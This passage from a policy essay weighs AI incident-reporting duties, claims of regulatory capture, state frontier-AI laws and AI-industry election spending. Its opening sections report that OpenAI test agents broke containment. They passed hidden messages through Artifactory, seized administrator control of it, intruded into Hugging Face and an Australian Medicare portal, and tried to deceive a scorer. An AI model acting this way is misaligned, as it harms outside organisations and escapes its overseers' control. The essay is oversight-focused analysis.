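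A research prototype that OpenAI (2026) never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. A duty that begins at release, such as a transparency report or the fact sheet Andreessen Horowitz proposes, would not have applied to it.

A model can also be more dangerous inside a company than on sale. Developers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, as OpenAI did in this test. OpenAI also let some agents reason at far greater length than its public products allow. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on those products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a prototype unknown to the public posed more risk than the products on sale.

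Information about unreleased models is also a prime target for spies, and government systems do not always keep such information safe. In January 2024 hackers broke into the system through which American chemical plants filed security assessments with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but it had to warn the plants that the files might have been taken. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department later proposed to collect AI reports by email.

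The risk of theft is a good reason to keep some things out of the reports. A description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and inspectors could read it at the company's offices instead. A notice that a model has broken into someone's server would be much less useful to a thief. The objection also applies to the voluntary arrangements that many opponents of reporting prefer, because access to an unreleased model is more useful to a spy than a quarterly report about it. Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers may give the government access to their models, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

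### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

OpenAI had warning signs for weeks. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, in which agents were passing messages through Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

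On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff took it offline, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed cybersecurity tests the day after that. The incident response leaders still did not realise that the agents had a message board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents. OpenAI disclosed this to Hugging Face on 20 July and to the public on 21 July.

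Opponents of a legal duty can fairly cite this as a success, since OpenAI took one day to publicly admit what it had found. The details came more slowly. As of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points, disclosing that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted these with the victim's much fuller account. OpenAI published its own full account on 26 August.

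OpenAI's first statement did not mention two missed warnings, the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July. The outside review by METR and Redwood did not cover them either, because OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### The Australian portal

In June another OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

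The break-in happened on 18 June, American time. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face affair, when it went back through what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to the email, and OpenAI knew what had happened for at least 29 of them.

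The Australian government was also slow to act. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the case the next day, nine days after the email. The public learned of the breach only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it later that month.

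OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and did not defend the delay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

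OpenAI took less than a day to inform a victim that had already gone public and contacted law enforcement, and about a month to inform one that had noticed nothing. Two cases cannot prove a pattern, and the difference could have innocent explanations, since the Australian breach was less serious and OpenAI had an enormous number of runs to check. But a third case also fits. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software package library RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them publicly.

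The problem extends beyond OpenAI to Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which also disclosed incidents months late in 2026, according to The Indian Express. The third premise therefore seems right that developers disclose failures late and incompletely, at least when nobody else has noticed them.

### What a 72-hour deadline would have changed

Seventy-two hours is a common deadline for reporting security failures. The EU's privacy law gives companies that long to report a breach of personal data. An American law of 2022 on critical infrastructure sets the same limit for serious cyberattacks, counted from when the company reasonably believes one has happened. For AI developers, Anthropic's framework proposes 15 days. The effect of either deadline depends on what starts the clock:

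| Event that starts the clock | Notice due after 72 hours | Notice due after 15 days | When OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about agents probing the network, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July | 20 July |
| Agents' control of Artifactory discovered, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August | 20 July |
| Australian breach recorded, 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | 10 September |

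If the 72 hours are counted from when a company knows that its model has harmed an outsider, a reporting duty would not have changed when Hugging Face learned what had happened, because OpenAI told it sooner than that. Officials might have learned more, though, if the reporting form had required companies to include earlier warnings.

If a duty had also covered failures of containment inside the company, OpenAI would have owed a notice by 8 July at the latest, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's main systems. The notice seems unlikely to have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's own responders had the logs on 27 June and let the test continue, and an official with a one-page notice would probably have done no better in three days. The duty might still have helped inside OpenAI, since a senior person would have had to sign the notice and might have asked why the agents were writing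 to one another.

The gain is clearer in the Australian case. Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If its staff had then taken the same five days to act, they would have closed the portal around 20 August instead of 15 September. In the weeks between those dates, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Several things would have stayed the same. No deadline would have shortened the 55 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it. A notice under American law would have gone to Washington, which would have had to pass it on to Canberra. The definition of a reportable incident might also have excluded the case, since Services Australia rated its impact as low. California's SB 53, for example, covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.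 (The FRONTIER Act has its own incident rule, which a later section describes.)

Early notices can be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI believed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer. A sensible rule would let companies correct a notice without penalty.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Australian breach through a review that no federal law required. A company that expected each discovery to bring a legal duty, news coverage and perhaps a fine might search its old logs less thoroughly. Lawmakers could also require monitoring, but monitoring costs far more than filing a notice, especially for a startup.

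### The voluntary alternative

The strongest objection to the third premise is that voluntary arrangements already exist. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still tests models in partnership with leading developers. Its testers can find things that a developer's report would omit, which is one advantage of an agreement over a written report. But an agreement about models intended for public release might not have covered OpenAI's prototype, and federal law does not require companies to sign or renew such agreements.

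On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that goes further, telling federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026).

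Under the signed order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026). Trump declined to sign that draft on 21 May because he disliked what he saw in it, according to PBS News. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the signed order as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

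For a startup, this arrangement is in some ways harder to plan for than the reporting duty Trump repealed, because a founder can calculate a model's training compute before buying chips but not its score on a secret test. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials could widen or narrow their review without public notice. According to Lau and colleagues, the White House shared its draft standards with the frontier labs in July, and no draft was publicly available by the end of that month. A small company outside that group therefore had no draft to comment on.

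OpenAI offered a different voluntary approach on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI acknowledged in The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) that it would have treated the Hugging Face intrusion as complex. The scheme therefore has no fixed publication deadline for the kind of failure that got OpenAI into trouble, although it promises an initial notice "as soon as possible" when a case affects a third party. The six reports released with the framework did not include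 the Australian breach, which OpenAI had known about for more than a month.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of six companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

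The Accord calls for an outside audit, which costs more than most reports, but it does not call for the companies to tell the government anything. The auditors report to the board committee, according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the Accord alone, OpenAI could have handled the Australian case entirely within the company.

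Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant step that should give people more confidence. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could pressure the evaluators they hire. Myers West pointed out that companies' voluntary commitments under Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. Her comparison is the best evidence that voluntary promises can be weakened, since a president and six companies replaced more detailed promises with a single page without having to repeal anything.

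The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Who can pay, and who would read the reports

The fourth premise is the easiest to defend at today's prices, because a developer that spends $140 million on a training run can pay for a few compliance staff. The intrusion in the Hugging Face case also took about 1,200 communicating agents and a large amount of computing power, and a company that can pay for such a test can afford to report when it goes wrong.

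The premise gets weaker as training gets cheaper, and it doesn't account for time, which startups have less of than money. It also doesn't cover companies that never train a large model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, took part in the intrusion alongside the prototype. A startup running many agents on an open-weight model with the safeguards removed might one day cause a similar incident and have no duty to report to anyone.

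Premise five is the weakest. In July, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. An office in that position could struggle to process quarterly reports from 15 companies, let alone judge whether a model's test results are alarming. The Australian inbox is another reason for doubt, since Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that it attracted hoaxes and that her officials could manage it better.

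But the same case is the best evidence that governments can use a report. OpenAI's email was late and went to the wrong place, but it described the flaw well enough for Services Australia to confirm it and close the portal. This required only ordinary security staff, and governments have many more of them than AI specialists. The US government has a similar capacity in "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that the Treasury has led since July to help agencies and companies fix software flaws that AI models discover. Incident notices could go there quickly. Reports on whether an unreleased model might evade human control need readers with rarer expertise, and without them Congress would be requiring reports that the government couldn't use.

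### The June action against Anthropic's models

The government can act against a developer without a reporting law. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The same bureau had proposed asking developers for quarterly reports in 2024.

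The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off everyone's access. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that Commerce acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding of one possible *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, and its executives travelled to Washington to make that case.

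In late June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 trusted American organisations. On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, complained that Commerce had never explained the controls.

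In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and inform it of "any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic thus had a reporting obligation that it had negotiated under pressure and that did not bind its rivals. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners for a time after talks with the government.

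Supporters of legislation argue that settled reporting rules would be more predictable than orders like the one issued on a Friday evening that took two products offline for nearly three weeks. On that narrow comparison, they are plainly right. A company can plan for a quarterly deadline and keep selling its product while it writes the report, but nobody could have planned for that order. A wait that long could cost a startup more than a year of compliance staff would, and a startup would have a harder time than a large company getting a meeting at the White House.

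A reporting law might not have prevented the order. Anthropic already published a good deal about its models, and this did not protect it. If the jailbreak came to light only after the launch, no earlier report could have described it. Commerce would also have kept its power over exports, and more information might have given it more reasons to use that power. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the government. In March the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company was suing over the label, a dispute that better reporting would not have settled.

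If officials had already had the developer's test results and staff who understood them, they would at least have depended less on warnings from other companies, one of them a large technology company with its own AI interests. They might have judged the jailbreak in days instead of weeks. But protecting developers from sudden suspensions requires a law that limits suspensions. Anthropic's draft bill does so by requiring a judge's order. A bill that kept the reporting duties but dropped that clause would give the government more information and leave developers about as exposed to another suspension order as Anthropic was in June.

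## Whether reporting duties shield large companies from competition

If reporting costs burden small companies more than large ones, a large company might welcome reporting duties. Opponents say this is why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for them. They call it *regulatory capture*, which happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this idea in 1971, writing that industries often seek regulation, partly because it can keep newcomers out.

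The accusation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Large AI developers support reporting duties. Their public statements and lobbying can settle this.
2. They do so in order to hold back rivals. Internal documents would be the best proof. Without them, one can check whether a company prefers terms that hurt its rivals to other terms that would be just as good for safety.
3. The duties would in fact hold back rivals. This depends on costs, delays and exemptions, whatever anyone's motives are.

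A company could sincerely want safer AI and still profit from a rule that shuts out competitors. A company could also try to use a rule to shut out competitors and fail because Congress exempted them from it.

### Which large developers support the duties

OpenAI supports federal reporting duties for large developers, and has done so more strongly since the summer of 2026. In its June blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked Congress to require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo a yearly outside audit. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on AI auditors,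 and said OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. Six days later he told lawmakers that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The June blueprint would have required reports only of incidents "involving deployed models", so it would not have covered a prototype's break-in at Hugging Face a month later. In a September post, Lehane said he wanted companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the breach there the day after that post.

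In the framework and draft bill described earlier, Anthropic has asked for more than OpenAI has. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, says in thezvi that the draft would also let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model and would make developers report when a model escapes containment and gets into outside systems.

Google's position is less clear. David Sacks says Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backs an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Google signed the White House Accord, but the accord doesn't require companies to report to the government.

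Meta also signed the Accord, but it has spent its political money resisting state rules. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that Meta set up two political committees in 2025, as it and other technology companies were warning that California's bills were too burdensome. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the spending to Meta's worry about a patchwork of state laws. A company can object to a patchwork and still accept one federal reporting duty, so Meta's spending doesn't show that it would oppose the FRONTIER Act.

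Developers of open-weight models are a varied group. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI has published the weights of some of its models. Lehane says OpenAI signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and he wants a federal law that does not become "open-weights policy by another name".

So the first claim is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not of large technology companies in general. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reports. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after Bruce Yandle's observation that preachers and illegal liquor sellers both gained from laws closing bars on Sundays. The alliance is a reason to check who wrote the details of the law, though it does not prove that the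 law is bad.

### Whether they want to hold back rivals

Sacks has accused Anthropic of bad motives since at least May 2025, when he said on the *All-In* podcast that it exaggerated real risks for headlines and that "there is an agenda here". Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, collects his later remarks. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, Sacks wrote that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious", and contrasted Amodei's high-minded words with his lobbyists' requests.

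Townhall reported that Sacks also asked in September why laboratories need Washington's permission to slow down. One answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so even a sincere developer would prefer a rule that binds everyone. Amodei says Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks over security and alignment concerns. But a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would also ask for a rule that binds everyone, so a company's support for such a rule doesn't establish its motive.

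Anthropic usually replies that the laws it supports exempt small developers. This is a good answer to the charge that it wants to crush startups in general, since it would be unlikely to ask Congress to exempt them if it did. The answer is weaker for the few startups that could become real competitors. Anthropic's spending test would cover a new laboratory with billions from investors, which is the kind of newcomer Anthropic has most reason to fear. Such a laboratory is also the kind most likely to build a dangerous model, so a company that cared only about safety would draw the line in much the same place.

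Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI needs much stricter rules, also suspects Anthropic of putting its business first, but for nearly the opposite reason. He complains that its draft would make it too hard for the government to block a model and would override state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard. OpenAI's blueprint is similar in that a federal evaluator could recommend changes to a model but not stop its release, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

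These terms would protect new competitors from the government just as they protect existing developers. This can also be regulatory capture, because a rule can serve the companies it governs without hurting their rivals. The published proposals support this accusation better than Sacks's. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise its language on state laws and is open to discussing the standard for blocking a model.

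OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). That gives them reasons to want predictable rules and a responsible image even if the rules don't affect competitors. Vice President Vance said on 14 September that he was uneasy that frontier companies themselves were asking for regulation. His unease is reasonable, but nobody seems to have produced a document showing that either company wants reporting duties to keep out rivals.

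### Fixed costs, when small developers are exempt

The opinion piece in amuse on X describes how fixed costs could help large companies even if no one conspires to help them. A firm with $5 billion in revenue can hire people to handle the paperwork and can wait out delays, while a laboratory of 12 engineers "with a better training run" cannot. The piece cites a June 2025 Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine, which described audits and impact assessments as natural places for regulatory capture to occur.

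However, according to the same piece, the FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company of twelve engineers would fall far below both thresholds. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on a "handful of companies".

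A company just above an exemption is a better test of whether reporting duties shield large companies. The illustrative compliance staff, at $1.5 million a year, would cost 0.3 percent of revenue at a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.003 percent at one with $50 billion. At a laboratory with no sales that spends $1 billion a year, the same staff would cost 0.15 percent of the budget. Both smaller companies are at a disadvantage, but even if the staff cost ten times as much, the difference seems unlikely to decide which companies survive.

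Fixed costs could therefore shield large developers if a rule relies on a low compute threshold alone, but would do little to shield them if it sets a high financial threshold. The amuse on X piece also raises a problem that an exemption only partly solves. If lawmakers model the required documents on what today's leaders already produce, those companies will have little to change, while a laboratory with a different technical approach may have to produce documents that make little sense for its models. The piece suggests asking whether each provision measures a danger or "merely rewards familiarity with a particular laboratory's methods".

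### A shortage of assessors

A company that must hire an outside assessor may miss its deadline if there are too few assessors. Suppose only three firms qualify, each handles one developer at a time, and an assessment takes nine months. Together they can finish four a year. If five companies need an assessment every year, the backlog will grow by one a year. If 15 do, it will grow by 11 a year, and most companies will miss the deadline. With four teams at each firm, capacity would rise to 16 a year, enough for all 15. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

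A shortage of assessors would favour large developers, which can pay to keep one on call. It would harm newcomers most if the law barred them from releasing a model before it was assessed. An annual audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework need not delay a release, although a company that misses the audit deadline may still have to explain why to the government.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very largest developers would need the scarcest kind of assessor, which the Commerce Department must license, so startups would not have to wait for one. But companies in the middle tier would also need yearly audits, and if the same few organisations did both the assessments and the audits, they would probably serve their largest customers first.

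Several proposals could shorten the queue for assessors. OpenAI proposes federal grants for new assessment organisations. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office review the assessor market every year, which the newsletter amuse on X calls "useful and late" because the review would report a shortage only after it had formed. The newsletter would prefer that Congress publish waiting times, set qualifications that a new assessor can meet, and decide whether a developer may take valid evidence from one assessor to another without repeating a year of work.

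With more assessors to choose from, developers could look for a lenient one. Cimino says Anthropic is still thinking about how to prevent this "evaluator shopping". Congress could require regular tests of the assessors' work, but strict tests would keep some assessors out and lengthen the queue again.

### The "DMV for AI" complaint

In August 2026 Sacks called the proposal for an AI version of FINRA a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that models would be held in a queue for tests and approval, that this would "slow us down horribly", and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

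His complaint was about requiring approval before release. A developer that owes the government a quarterly notice or an incident report can release its model while it writes the report. The complaint therefore does not apply to the reporting duty that Trump repealed in 2025 or to the transparency and incident reports in the 2026 bills.

The argument applies much better to Representative Josh Gottheimer's plan for mandatory government review of the most advanced models. OpenAI's blueprint falls between the two. Once the federal testing centre, CAISI, had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI could not refuse permission, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with another framework,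 under which the government can block or reverse a release. OpenAI's version could still delay a release, but only until the deadline.

The third claim is much more plausible for approval requirements than for reporting duties. During a three-month wait for approval, a large company can keep selling its older models, while a young laboratory waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and still has to pay its engineers. The same wait would therefore give the large company an advantage. If a bill combines reporting duties with a power to block models, each needs a separate judgment.

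### Companies that build on open-weight models

Companies that modify open-weight models could face reporting duties meant for developers of very large models if a law adds the original developer's training compute to their own, as in the earlier example of Kimi K2.5.

Other duties are difficult or impossible to meet once a model's weights are published. A developer can't protect weights from theft when anyone can download them, so OpenAI's blueprint limits that duty to unreleased weights. A developer also can't see what other people do with their copies, so it could report only the incidents it hears about. A law that didn't account for these limits would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, including Anthropic and, for its best models, OpenAI.

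Lehane argues that most open models compete "not at the frontier, but on cost, control, and latency" (latency is the time a user waits for an answer). If so, a high threshold would exempt most of them today. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, which would put more of them above a fixed threshold.

OpenAI's blueprint also proposes a government purchasing rule that could matter more to these companies than any reporting duty. Federal agencies would have to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and could not buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the system as deployed, including its safeguards, rather than the model alone. A startup that runs an open-weight frontier model with its own safeguards might therefore need its own evaluation, while a competitor that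 resells access to OpenAI's model could perhaps rely on OpenAI's. The blueprint does not explain who would pay for the startup's evaluation or how long it would take. The rule could well shield OpenAI from competition, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

### The interests behind Little Tech

Critics of Andreessen Horowitz similarly question its motives. Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, wrote in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that the firm spends money "to promote the interests of their investment portfolio". In his view, it opposes large technology companies only when they compete with its startups, and is happy to sell those startups to them.

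The firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) lists among them the coding company Cursor and LM Arena, which ranks AI models. The firm also led the first funding round of Thinking Machines and invested in Safe Superintelligence, two young laboratories that a spending test could cover, so it has a direct financial interest in the rules for companies just above the spending threshold.

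The firm also owns part of OpenAI, a stake that the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes as large. This complicates the accusation, because reporting duties that protected OpenAI from competition would make the stake more valuable, yet the firm campaigns against them. It may doubt that the protection would be worth much, or it may expect to gain more from the younger companies it owns.

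The reply to Karpf is that having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make the argument for it wrong. Whether a fixed cost burdens a small company more is a matter of arithmetic, whoever benefits from the answer. The same reply applies to Sacks's criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI. Interests matter more when readers can't check a factual claim, such as Guido Appenzeller's that unnamed founders have put off expanding to Europe, or OpenAI's that its public products would have flagged its agents' behaviour. Readers then have good reason to consider who is making the claim.

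### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Both camps have paid for election advertising, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and supports a single, light federal rule. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter oversight. Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

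The totals in the table come from different sources and dates. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports how much Leading the Future raised, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much Public First raised. Both spending figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Meta's refunds come from The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which relays a New York Times report.

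| Group | Money raised | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million in 2025 | At least $54 million |
| Public First | $80 million by late September 2026, half of it from Anthropic | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Meta's four super PACs, for state elections | $65 million from Meta, which later got $25 million back | At most $40 million of Meta's money |

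Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million in total to industry-affiliated groups. The largest donors also gave to other causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to help Republicans.

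Spending on lobbying was much lower. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, about half of it in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say the super PACs are independent of them, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the group not use it for elections. The nonprofit can still use that gift for its other work and spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

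The most expensive contest was the June congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two networks on that race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. NDTV Profit's figures are slightly higher, at $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Bores lost, even though the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

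The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Another donor, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won in November. So did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of them were running in safe seats.

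Leading the Future's spending did not reliably secure opposition to new rules. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. It also backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary, praising him as a proven champion on AI, and he introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the primary.

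## State laws and the demand for one federal rule

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, federal law no longer required developers to report on very large AI models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. Investors argued that differing state rules hurt small companies most, because each additional state's rules add a fixed cost. They and the larger developers asked Congress for *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

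State efforts began before the repeal. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, in August 2024, while the federal duty was still in force. But the repeal strengthened the states' case for acting. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as filling a gap left by a stalled federal debate. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

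Congress can preempt state law in several ways. It can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and let states demand more. It can set a ceiling that states may not exceed. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them. If a federal law does not mention state law, courts still apply *conflict preemption*, which displaces a state rule mainly where a company could not obey both laws.

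### Three laws on very large models

The table draws on the texts of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
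| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Transparency report, incident reports | As in California |
| Further duties above the revenue line | Safety framework, published risk summaries, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
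| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

New York deliberately modeled its AI law on California's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by their spending on compute, and that she and the legislature had already agreed to replace this test with a revenue threshold. The amendment followed in March 2026 and also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

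### Which startups the three laws reach

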